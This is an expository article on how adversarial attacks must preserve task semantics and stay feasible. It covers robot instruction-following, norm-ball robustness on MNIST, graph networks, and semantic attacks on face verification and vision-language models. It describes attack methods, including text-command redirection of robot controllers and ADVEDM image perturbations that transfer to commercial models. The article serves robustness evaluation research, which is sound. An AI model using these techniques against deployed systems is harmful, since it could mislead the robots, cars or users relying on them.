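# Invariance and feasibility constraints on adversarial perturbations

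## What does it mean for an attack to leave the task unchanged?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input or environment chosen to make a model fail. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace early cases to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that such changes could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. About a decade later, attacks on images made the subject well known. An attacker could make a neural network name the wrong object by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Similar attacks now target speech recognition, malware detection and robots.

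Researchers use adversarial attacks to test models. If a model handles one case and fails on an altered version, the failure exposes a weakness only if the alteration left the right answer unchanged or the evaluator worked out the new one. The alteration must also be one that could happen, and some agent must still be able to do the task.

A person tells an office delivery robot to bring the red cup, which is on the kitchen table. Normally, the robot brings it. An attacker then makes one of four changes.

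The attacker might lay a patterned tablecloth under the cup. The cup, its position and the request stay the same, and the same movements would still succeed. If the robot now closes its gripper on a printed flower, the failure is good evidence of a problem in its vision or control.

The attacker could instead move the cup to a shelf. The old movements no longer work, but the task is the same and a competent robot could do it. A robot that reaches for the empty spot on the table was repeating a motion rather than locating the cup. An evaluator who scores the robot by comparing its arm movements with yesterday's recording also makes a mistake, because they will mark a perfect delivery as an error.

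Suppose instead that the attacker replaces the red cup with a blue one. A robot that stops and reports that it can't find a red cup has behaved correctly, and an evaluator who scores this as a failure is mistaken. A robot that brings the blue cup makes the opposite error from a robot confused by a tablecloth, because the right answer changed but the robot's answer did not. Researchers call such a case an invariance-based adversarial example.

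Finally, the attacker locks the kitchen door. The robot fails because it has no key. Any other robot without a key would also fail, so we cannot infer from this failure how well the robot sees, plans or grasps.

### Tasks, policies and the facts that matter

Rules about what an attack must leave unchanged make sense only if the attack modifies an existing input, and not every definition of an attack requires that. Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even if the attacker did not make it by modifying an existing input.

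*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, defines a task as a triple (ℓ, e, G), where ℓ is the instruction, e is the configuration of the environment, and G is the success predicate, the test of whether an episode completed the task. For the office robot, ℓ is "bring the red cup", e is the layout of the rooms and the things in them, and G returns 1 if the red cup reaches the right desk before time runs out and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations. Here the policy receives camera images and the instruction, but not e itself.

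Designers write G in different ways, which changes what "completed" means. *RoboPRO* (2026), another manipulation benchmark, applies its success function to the final state and tracks collisions separately, so a robot that delivers the cup but bumps a cabinet on the way succeeds on one measure and fails on the stricter one. Some predicates in *ManipScope* (2026) can record a success when the robot grasps a wrong object along with the right one, so a robot that brought back both a red and a blue cup would pass.

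A label oracle is the person, rule or program whose answer counts as right for any input. For a photograph, it is usually a human viewer. For the office robot, it is whoever or whatever can determine the correct behaviour in a given scene.

A semantic mapping, φ, is a function from an input or scene to the facts that matter for the task, such as which object is involved, where it is and what the agent should do with it. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre et al., 2026) uses such a mapping for robots whose controllers turn camera images and a written command directly into motion. The mapping takes the full physical state and returns relations such as "the bowl is on the stove". It leaves out lighting, the exact path of the arm and the colour of the table.

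The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make, usually a distance ε. For an image, the distance might be the largest change to any pixel, and for a sentence, the number of edited characters.

### Three conditions on a change

With these terms one can write down which changes an attacker may make. Let x be the original input or scene, x′ the altered one, F the set of inputs or scenes that are physically or logically possible, and d a measure of distance. The admissible changes are

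A(x) = { x′ : φ(x′) = φ(x), x′ ∈ F, d(x, x′) ≤ ε }.

The formula requires that the facts that matter stay the same, that the altered version could exist, and that the change is within budget. It combines definitions that developed separately in several fields, and no single author wrote it. The survey by Vassilev and colleagues shows how much the weight given to each part varies among those fields.

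Researchers who attack image classifiers rely mostly on the perturbation budget, reasoning that a person will still recognise a picture whose pixels have barely changed. Text has no such continuous scale, so designers of text attacks require the altered text to keep the original meaning. In security, the hard part is feasibility, because a modified program has to run and the fields of a network traffic record have to be consistent with one another. Two research groups found that attack methods from continuous domains such as images produce infeasible examples on such data. For attacks on physical objects, feasibility includes working despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera.

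Puthumanaillam and colleagues use nearly the whole formula in one setting. Their attacker may alter only the text of a robot's command, and the altered text must pass four checks. Its distance from the original must be at most ε. It must be readable, within limits on length and permitted characters. It must still count as the original command under a fixed normalisation rule or in the judgement of human annotators. And it must not contain words that describe the attacker's goal. If the command is to put the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate, a slight misspelling of "stove" is admissible, but "put the bowl on the plate" is not. The last check, which has no counterpart in the general formula, is needed because a robot that obeys a replacement command has followed its instructions and so reveals no weakness in how it understands them.

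The budget is the easiest part for a designer to drop. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or add a wide border, and viewers will tolerate this as long as they can follow the fight. The change is large and obvious but preserves the content, so a small ε would exclude an attack that people carry out in practice. The office robot gives the converse case, since the tablecloth may alter far more pixels in a camera image than the blue cup does. Distance and meaning are therefore separate constraints, even if a designer later uses distance as a stand-in for meaning.

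### When the correct action changes

Whether moving the cup is an admissible change depends on what φ records. If φ includes the cup's position, φ(x′) differs from φ(x) and the formula excludes the attack. If φ records only the goal and the identity of the cup, the attack is admissible, but the evaluator has to query the label oracle for the correct action in the new scene. The finer mapping, which includes position, suits a test of whether irrelevant visual detail disturbs the robot. A claim about whether the robot can fetch a cup needs the coarser mapping, because the robot has to find the cup to fetch it.

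Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) formalize the same distinction in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* for language models that learn a task from worked examples in the prompt. Let g be the mapping that gives the correct output for every input. A change from x to x̃ is task-preserving if the changed example is given the answer g(x̃), and also label-preserving if g(x̃) equals the old answer y. Changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film reverses its sentiment, but the example remains correct once the researchers relabel it. Adding the marbles' weight to a problem that asks how many there are leaves the answer unchanged. Changing the tablecloth is label-preserving, while moving the cup is only task-preserving because the answer must be updated. In the sentiment experiments, correctly relabelled examples still lowered accuracy across model families, in some cases below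 what the model achieved with no examples. Recomputing the answer therefore doesn't stop the attack, but it rules out wrong labels as the cause.

By this reasoning, even the swapped cup can be a fair test if the evaluator accepts "there is no red cup" as correct. But G must then reward a report instead of a delivery, which makes it a different task under the definition above.

Work on language also shows why φ has to be specific to the task. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) describes a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but changes its correct label. An edit can also change what a passage says without changing the correct answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), the attack appends a sentence to a paragraph, but the sentence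 must not contradict the correct answer to the question. If an edit alters what the task depends on, a different output may be right. *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (2021) notes that a parser, which translates sentences into formal queries, makes no error when it gives a new and correct query for a sentence whose meaning has changed.

The two kinds of change require different abilities. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes invariant systems, which behave the same in all conditions, from responsive systems, which adjust to them. Its example contrasts a car that drives identically on every road with one that slows when snow hides the surface. Invariance is enough when the tablecloth changes, but it causes the failure when the cup moves. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* illustrates this failure with a policy that behaves much as before even when the target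 object, the instruction or the object's position has changed.

### False pictures and altered worlds

All four changes in the kitchen were environment attacks, in which the attacker changes the world and the agent may see it correctly. In an observation attack, the attacker falsifies what the agent sees and leaves the world as it is. For example, a tampered video feed might show the cup on the shelf when it is on the table.

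*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives a clear formal example. At each step the attacker adds a small δ to the observation that the policy receives, while the physical state continues to evolve under its own dynamics. The budget ε limits the change to each coordinate of the observation in raw units, so a value chosen for one environment does not carry over to another. For such an attack, φ has to apply to the true scene, because the successful movement depends on the cup's actual position rather than its position in the image. It is harder to say whether a robot that sees only the false image could have known the actual position.

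An attack on the environment can also have a budget. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) uses ε to limit how far the attack may move the environment's own state. To save computation, the paper builds the attack on recorded trajectories and knowingly ignores the further changes that an altered state may cause.

That chain reaction makes the two types harder to distinguish. A false image can make the robot's arm sweep the cup to the floor, and the cup is still there once the feed is accurate again. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tests for this with adversarial patches, printed patterns that disturb a robot's vision. The researchers return a simulator to states that the robot reached under the patch, remove the patch, and let the same policy continue with the same number of steps left. This separates the errors that the patch causes while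 it is in view from a lasting loss of the ability to recover. Evaluating an observation attack that lasts more than a moment therefore requires checking the state of the world both before and after the attack.

Software agents supply a case that fits neither description. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures what it calls environment robustness by changing the format of an agent's data and tools while keeping the content. For example, a flight record gives its departure as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00, or a tool's parameter has a new name. The test translates the agent's calls back before executing them, so the underlying environment does not change, and the information the agent reads is still true.

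The score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, most scores were close to 1, while rewording the instructions produced much clearer differences between models. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their format changes cover only part of what agents encounter in practice, and they exclude adversarial attacks. Nobody searched for the most damaging renaming, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents would withstand an attacker who did.

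Their study also shows that a label oracle can fail without an attacker. Earlier work had found errors, including wrong reference answers, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of the benchmarks, a customer-service simulation. Measured accuracy rose when their study excluded those 24 tasks.

### Possible changes and solvable tasks

Under the coarser φ, the locked door satisfies all three conditions. The goal and the cup are the same, people lock doors every day, and the bolt travels perhaps two centimetres. Yet no policy can deliver the cup. The formula for A(x) requires the change to be feasible, but it doesn't require the task to remain solvable, meaning that some policy could still complete it.

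Changes that make a task harder are more common than changes that make it impossible. Jensen and colleagues divide an application into a system, its task and its environment, and argue that a change to the task or environment can make the task inherently harder, so that even a theoretically optimal system would do worse. Weather, traffic and roadworks all affect a self-driving car in this way. They conclude that a system is robust only relative to its alternatives. They discuss only changes that no adversary designed, but their argument also applies to attacks, since a blocked road makes a route equally difficult whether a storm or a saboteur blocked it. If anything, the argument matters more under attack, because an attacker who searches only for failures can easily produce them by making the task impossible.

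When an attack makes the task harder, the raw drop in performance can overstate the robot's weakness. Suppose the office robot completes 95 of 100 deliveries on ordinary days and 60 of 100 after somebody fills the corridor with boxes, a drop of 35. If the best possible robot would complete all 100 before the change but only 70 after it, then 30 of those 35 lost deliveries are due to the boxes. The robot's shortfall against the best possible performance has grown from 5 to 10, which is a real weakness but much smaller than the raw drop.

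The same problem arises when developers use attacks for training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the effects of a perturbation compound along a trajectory. Attacks that are too strong can make the task effectively unsolvable, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from, while attacks that are too weak produce little robustness.

In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so evaluators only show that success remains possible. *ManipScope*, for example, runs a scripted expert to check that its tasks are feasible before fixing the starting states. The expert's success proves that a task can be solved, but its failure doesn't prove the task impossible, because a better policy might have succeeded. Feasibility also depends on the time limit. If a colleague unlocks the kitchen after twenty minutes, the robot can complete its task with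 a limit of half an hour but not with a limit of ten minutes.

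## Can a limit on distance guarantee that the task stays the same?

Attacks on image classifiers are usually limited only by a perturbation budget ε. The attacker may then choose any point in the ε-ball around the original image x, which contains every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ0 norm is the number of changed pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label it gives at every point in the ball.

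This definition leaves out the label oracle. It works only if every point in the ball has the same right answer as the centre. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption and then tests it. Some definitions include the requirement. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), x′ is an adversarial example only if it lies within the allowed distance and a ground-truth classifier puts it in the same class as x. Nonsensical inputs have a separate label, so turning a photograph into noise doesn't count. But an evaluator who uses this definition has to know the right label of every altered image, and researchers introduced the distance limit largely to avoid that.

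### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, and the right label is A below 1 and B from 1 upwards. The test inputs are 0 and 2. A model that answers A everywhere within 0.8 of 0 and B everywhere within 0.8 of 2 makes no mistakes in either range.

If the radius is raised to 1.2, the ball around 0 extends to 1.2, so a model that answers A throughout it is wrong between 1 and 1.2. The ball around 2 starts at 0.8 and overlaps the first. A model whose answer is constant in each ball must therefore give the same answer across both, so it gets one of the two test inputs wrong. This happens at any radius above 1, because both balls then contain the point 1. It happens wherever the right label changes between the two inputs.

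A radius below 1 can also be too large. If the correct label changes at 0.6 instead of 1, a model that answers A up to 0.8 is wrong between 0.6 and 0.8. The model still labels both test inputs correctly, and its answers don't conflict, so an evaluator who has only the two inputs and their labels would record perfect robust accuracy.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave this second kind of error a name and paired it with the familiar one. Write f for the model, O for the label oracle and x* for the altered input, and suppose that the model is right about the original x. The two failures are

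- sensitivity-based: f(x*) ≠ f(x) while O(x*) = O(x);
- invariance-based: f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x).

Jacobsen and colleagues call the first of these perturbation-based. Their 2018 formal definition required only that the model's answer change and be wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) added the explicit condition that the oracle's answer stay the same.

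The same altered input can be an example of either failure, depending on where the attacker started. If the right label changes at 1 but the model switches at 1.2, the model is wrong at 1.1. An attacker who moved there from 0 changed the right answer but not the model's, while one who moved there from 2 changed only the model's. Even a thorough search for sensitivity-based examples can miss errors. A model that answers A to every input is wrong about 2, but it has no sensitivity-based examples because no change to an input alters its answer.

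Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found the same gap in a nearly perfect classifier. Its task was to tell apart two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions by a point's distance from the centre, but it ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates. A sensitivity-based attack could move a point around the outer sphere until much of its distance from the centre came from the ignored coordinates, and the classifier then assigned it to the inner sphere. This attack failed on every inner point. An invariance-based attack could increase the ignored coordinates of an inner point until it lay on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. That attack failed on every outer point. An evaluator who ran only the usual sensitivity-based attack on a test set of mostly inner points would have judged the classifier robust.

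The 2018 experiments had no distance limit. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that they could run backwards, and separated the part of its output that determined the class from the rest. They then combined the class-determining part from one photograph with the remaining part from another and ran the classifier backwards to reconstruct an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first. A search-based version of the attack had a similar effect on a standard network.

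Without a limit on distance, though, an attacker can succeed trivially. Tramèr and colleagues note that the attacker could replace a picture of an 8 with any unmodified image of another digit that the model misclassifies as an 8. They therefore looked for invariance-based examples inside the ε-ball, although the usual definition rests on the assumption that there are none there.

### Changing a digit within the budget

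Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust at large radii.

The attack made its changes without using the model under test. For each original digit, it searched training images of other digits, applied small rotations, shifts and changes of size that normally leave a digit recognizable, and chose the version closest to the original. Under the ℓ0 norm, it then grouped the pixels that differed between the two images and kept only the groups needed to make the new digit, which halved the number of changed pixels on average. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it moved every pixel towards its value in the other image as far as the budget allowed.

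Forty people then labelled the results. Each saw 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The ℓ0 attack changed the label of 55% of its images by altering an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. The ℓ∞ attack changed 21% of labels at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers altered images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the budget, changing 26% of labels at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. The automatic ℓ∞ attack therefore missed most of the label changes that the 0.4 budget allowed.

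The published counts for the ℓ0 attack add up to 107 images out of 100: 55 with over 70% agreement on a new label, 34 with over 70% agreement on the old label, and 18 with neither. The 2019 report of what appears to be the same study gives 48 instead of 55, and 14 instead of 21 for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3. The larger numbers probably include every image whose most common label changed, since both papers use that looser rule to choose images for testing the models. Under the 70% rule, the attacks were somewhat less successful but still violated the assumption that the ball preserves the label.

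Tramèr and colleagues next tested six models on the altered images that people had labelled differently from the originals. Two had gone through adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. Three used other defences: one based on a sparse Fourier transform, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), and a binary variant of ABS. The results for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 were as follows.

| Model | Correct under the usual attack | Agreement with people on changed digits |
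|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 92% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Sparse Fourier | 8% | 19% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 1% | 5% |

The two models that best resisted the usual attack never recognised the new digit. But the last column seems to be based on only 21 images, so the undefended model's 33% is seven images. That model's lead also depends on the choice of undefended network. In the 2019 report, the undefended baseline recognised none of the ℓ∞ images, the same as most of the defended models.

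Stronger evidence comes from training the same network in different ways. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture at radii from 0 to 0.4, and its agreement with people fell as the radius rose. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of a small network on the hand-made digits before and after adversarial training at 0.3. Its accuracy on them, judged by human labels, dropped from 80.0% to 57.9%, while its accuracy under the usual attack rose from 0% to 88.9%. Training on both kinds of example at once gave 71.0% on the hand-made digits and 79.0% under the usual attack, but this worked only with labels from people. When the attack algorithm assigned the labels, training the undefended network on invariance-based examples cut its accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%.

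All of these experiments used MNIST and kept changes within a budget. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave the model's answer the same, and describes it as an open question whether robustness to small changes extends to these large ones.

### A correct proof about the wrong label

One model that Tramèr and colleagues tested came with a certificate, a mathematical proof that for 87% of test images, the model would give the original label to every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the 100 images altered automatically within that limit, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made images. A model that never changed its answer would have scored almost exactly the same, since people gave new labels to 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-made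 ones.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that the prediction is constant within the ball. "Robust accuracy" treats the original label as right everywhere in the ball, so it counts a constant prediction that matches this label as correct throughout.

The example on the line helps explain how such a model can also score well on ordinary test images. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so two different digits usually differ by almost 1 at some pixel, and balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap. People see a new digit before the change is halfway complete, just as the right label on the line could change at 0.6. The dataset contains no partly changed digits, so neither training nor testing penalises the model for getting them wrong.

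Tramèr and colleagues add that a model needs some feature that predicts the label in the dataset and persists under large changes to the input. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8, though it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. They also construct a simple mathematical example. One feature, equal to +½ or −½, determines the right label, while another, equal to +1 or −1, has the same sign as the first in nearly all of the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second feature is almost always right on that data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing the first feature by slightly more than ½ reverses the right label.

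If developers know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training so that the model can't rely on it. Rotating and shifting the MNIST digits this way brought the models closer to human judgement, but models trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

### Why no radius works

The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues prove depends on how the distance relates to the labels. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs in x's class are closer to x than any input in another class. They define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different meaningful label.

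Suppose the distance is not aligned at x. Then some x₂ of another class lies at distance ε*(x), and some x₁ of the same class lies at least as far away. If developers train the model to be constant within a radius no greater than ε*(x), the training objective does not prevent it from misclassifying x₁. If they choose a larger radius, the ball contains x₂, and a model that is constant within it misclassifies x₂.

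The argument assumes that the oracle has a definite answer for every meaningful input, that the model is right about x, and that robustness means a constant prediction throughout the ball. Too large a radius forces the model to make an error, while a small one only allows it. The result shows that no choice of radius can guarantee a model that labels both x₁ and x₂ correctly, though it does not rule out such a model.

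The ℓ2 distance between two ordinary photographs can be a poor guide to whether they show the same object. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) replaced a tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry, which changed the image by 23.2 in the ℓ2 norm. A nearly invisible change spread over the same photograph measured 24.3. Any ℓ2 limit large enough to allow the nearly invisible change therefore also allows the strawberry.

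Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, one could store a single example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest one. Conversely, one could use a perfect classifier to define such a distance, as 0 between inputs of the same class and 1 between inputs of different classes.

### Graphs where the right label can be calculated

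People can't tell what a large network of connections means by looking at it, as they can with an altered digit. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph from their features and their links to other nodes. A node might be a scientific paper, its links citations and its class the paper's field. The usual budget limits how many links an attacker may add or remove. If a paper has only two citations, a budget of two edits lets the attacker remove all its links, or change them so that they may be better evidence for another field.

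Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs by a process they knew exactly. It assigns each node to one of two classes by a coin flip, draws the node's features from a distribution that depends on the class, and links nodes of the same class with one probability and nodes of different classes with another. Because they knew the process, they could calculate which class was more likely for a given node after any edit. They used this calculation, known as the Bayes optimal classifier, as the label oracle. If an edit changed the more likely class but the neural network kept its previously correct answer, they counted the case as over-robustness.

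For most nodes, the more likely class had changed in a large fraction of the graphs that the usual budgets allowed. Every graph neural network the researchers tested was over-robust, and over-robustness made up a considerable part of the robustness measured by conventional tests. The standard measure can't distinguish robustness from over-robustness because it counts every unchanged answer as a success. The networks became much less over-robust when the researchers also let them use the known labels of other nodes, without reducing test accuracy or robustness against ordinary attacks.

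Gosch and colleagues also prove that for a newly added node, some classifier has the best possible accuracy and neither adversarial nor over-robust examples. This is consistent with the trade-off for images because the two results define robustness differently. Gosch and colleagues require a constant answer only where the oracle's answer is constant, whereas the norm-ball definition requires one everywhere within ε of the input. The trade-off therefore comes from the shape of the ball, and a model can be robust in their sense without losing accuracy.

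The researchers' oracle returns the more likely class, which isn't always the node's actual class. It can identify the more likely class exactly only because they wrote the process that generated the graphs. They saw similar patterns in real graphs, where nobody knows that process.

### Measuring distance by direction and place

If the shape of the ball is the problem, one remedy is to change it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called projected displacement. Under this measure, a change is large only if it moves the image towards another class, and the movement is compared with the distance to that class.

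They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the right label. Let g(x, u) be the distance from x to the edge of its class in that direction. The threat of a change δ is then

threat(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves along u. On the line, with the label changing at 1, a move of 0.5 to the right from 0 has a threat of 0.5. A move of 50 to the left has a threat of 0, because everything to the left is in class A. The same move of 0.5 to the right has a threat of 5 if it starts from 0.9, where the edge is only 0.1 away. An ordinary norm would assign 0.5 to both moves to the right and 50 to the harmless one.

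Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labelling is constant up to a threat of 1 around every input, and that any model without this property must misclassify something. Requiring stability under the exact measure therefore never conflicts with requiring correct answers. But the exact measure depends on the true class boundaries, and anyone who knew those would already have solved the task, as we would expect from the proof about aligned distances.

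The practical version estimates the boundaries from training images. It picks 50 representative images from every other class, treats the direction towards each one as unsafe, and assumes that the boundary lies halfway there. For ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, that gives 49,950 directions per image.

To test projected displacement, the researchers applied 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, compression and fog at various strengths, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and treated these changes as safe. They used the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes as unsafe changes. Many of the corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes in the ℓ∞ norm, so no ℓ∞ budget could separate the two groups. A threshold on projected displacement could allow most of the corruptions and exclude the unsafe changes. DreamSim, a neural network that other researchers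 had tuned on human judgements of similarity, separated the groups about as well, but it depends on those judgements and lacks an efficient way to bring an attack back within the budget.

The test was easier than the problem with the digits because its unsafe changes replaced one whole photograph with another, and did not include the smallest edit that would turn one object into another. The measure also defines an unsafe direction as the replacement of one photograph with another. The researchers assumed that common corruptions preserve the label and did not ask people to relabel the results, although they note that severe weather and digital effects tend to remove most of the signal. The threshold is also approximate. In one of their examples, motion blur on a photograph of a rose hip scores 1.30, above the threshold of 1, but the fruit is still recognisable.

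Muthukumar and colleagues also measured the robust accuracy of six leading models at ε = 16/255, counting only attacks within both the ℓ∞ limit and the same numerical limit on threat. Accuracy rose for every model, from 25% to 32% for the best and from 4% to 17% for the weakest, and some models changed rank. They take the rise as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes, but it is weak evidence for that, because a model's robust accuracy can't fall when the attacker has fewer options, whichever options the evaluator removes. They also made the attacks for the ℓ∞ ball and then adjusted them to fit the new limit, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the new measure would often find more failures.

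### What a norm ball is still good for

Computing a norm requires no training data or knowledge of the task, and an attack program can quickly check whether a candidate is within the limit. Two laboratories that use the same dataset, norm and ε are testing against the same set of changes. This makes possible public leaderboards such as RobustBench, which ranks models by robust accuracy. To reproduce a threshold on projected displacement, a laboratory would also need the same training images, representatives and guess about where each class ends.

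Certificates also depend on this precision. A proof has to cover infinitely many images, so someone must define the set exactly, and nobody has a formula for "every image that a person would still read as a 3". Despite their criticism, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) call robustness within a norm a useful benchmark task.

If the ball is small enough that the right answer is the same throughout, every changed prediction inside it is a real error. People can help to test whether a given radius is small enough by relabelling images deliberately altered to change the class, as they did for the digits. Random noise of the same size would be a poor check. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of size 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm that can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, whereas random noise of that size means nothing to a viewer. The same radius can also be small enough for some images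 and too large for others, since the 2019 experiments found that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other.

A small enough radius keeps the test valid, but training a model to pass that test may not protect it from attacks outside that radius. On MNIST, even models trained at radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended models to larger changes that turned one digit into another.

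## How can an attack designer specify what must be preserved?

A designer who can't rely on distance has to state φ, the mapping from an input to the facts that matter, in a form a computer can apply. People can relabel a few hundred digits, but an attack may try thousands of candidates before it finds one that succeeds. Designers have therefore used neural networks that recognise content, test suites that the altered object must pass, and proofs that a certain kind of change can't affect the answer.

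### Learned mappings

A face-verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, so for this task φ should return a person's identity. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks such systems without limiting the change to each pixel. It describes each photograph by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the hair is blond, and uses an image generator G to redraw the photograph x to fit a new list. The edited photograph is G(x, c′), where c′ differs from the original list c in one entry. The attack then searches blends of the original and edited photographs for one that the system mistakes for a different person chosen by the attacker.

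The researchers selected 17 attributes, mostly facial expressions and hair colours, that they treated as irrelevant to identity. In effect, they specified φ by listing what may change and relying on the generator to keep everything else fixed. This suits the task better than an ε-ball, because a woman who dyes her hair is the same person however many pixels change.

But the generator makes mistakes. If the list stays the same, G(x, c) should equal x, yet the generator returned a slightly different photograph, and the researchers added a step to reduce the error. Similar errors presumably occur when the hair colour changes, and they may affect the eyes or the jaw. The search has one term that rewards fooling the system and another that keeps the blend smooth, but none that keeps the face recognisable as the same person. It may therefore favour blends in which the generator has altered the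 face itself.

Generated table rows are easier to check than generated faces, because many rows obey written rules, while no equation defines a person's identity. In a loan application, for example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that take such rows as input. Nineteen enforced relationships between fields explicitly, for instance by correcting any row that broke a rule. Thirteen, including a few of the same studies, relied on indirect methods, mostly generators trained to imitate real rows. In one test the review cites, up to 99% of the rows from such generators broke the rules.

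*ADVEDM* (2025) applies a learned mapping to a whole scene. It attacks vision-language models in systems that plan the actions of cars and robot arms. These models take an image and text and reply in text. The attack removes one object from the model's description of the scene, or adds one that isn't there, and leaves the rest of the description mostly unchanged. Earlier attacks disrupted the model's interpretation of the whole image. Under one such attack, a driving system described a plate of fruit and a cat and made no driving decision.

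The formal definition divides the model's output into descriptions D₁, …, Dₙ, one for each object. Let t be the target object and I the image, with primes for the versions under attack. The attack tries to make Sim(D′ₜ, Dₜ) as small as possible, subject to

Sim(D′ᵢ, Dᵢ) > δ for every other object i, and ‖I′ − I‖ < ε.

Sim measures how close two texts are in meaning, and δ is the lowest acceptable similarity. Attackers can't see the part of the system that writes the descriptions, so they target the image encoder, the network that turns the picture into vectors, and try to keep the vectors for the other regions close to their original values.

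To measure how well this worked, the researchers had five models describe 1,000 photographs before and after each attack. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo then listed the objects in each description. The preservation rate is the share of the original objects that the model still mentions under attack, or |D′ ∩ D| / |D|, where D is the set of objects in the original description and D′ is the set in the description under attack. The averages are below, with three earlier attacks first.

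| Attack | Attack success rate | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 73.9% | 19.2% |
| MF-it | 83.1% | 14.8% |
| MF-ii | 85.2% | 11.3% |
| *ADVEDM*, removing an object | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| *ADVEDM*, adding an object | 70.2% | 71.6% |

An attack succeeded in this test if the target object disappeared from the description or appeared in it, as intended. An attack that stops the model from describing any objects also removes the target, so a high success rate can't show that an attack was selective. The preservation rate can show this. It fell to about 35% for removal and 40% for addition when the researchers dropped the part of the attack that protects the other regions. It also fell sharply when they raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 12/255 or more.

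The attacks were also selective against models whose encoders the attacker could not use. The researchers built attacks on four public encoders, with the perturbation budget doubled to 16/255, and tested them on commercial versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Removal succeeded in 57.7% of cases, and the preservation rate was 70.0%.

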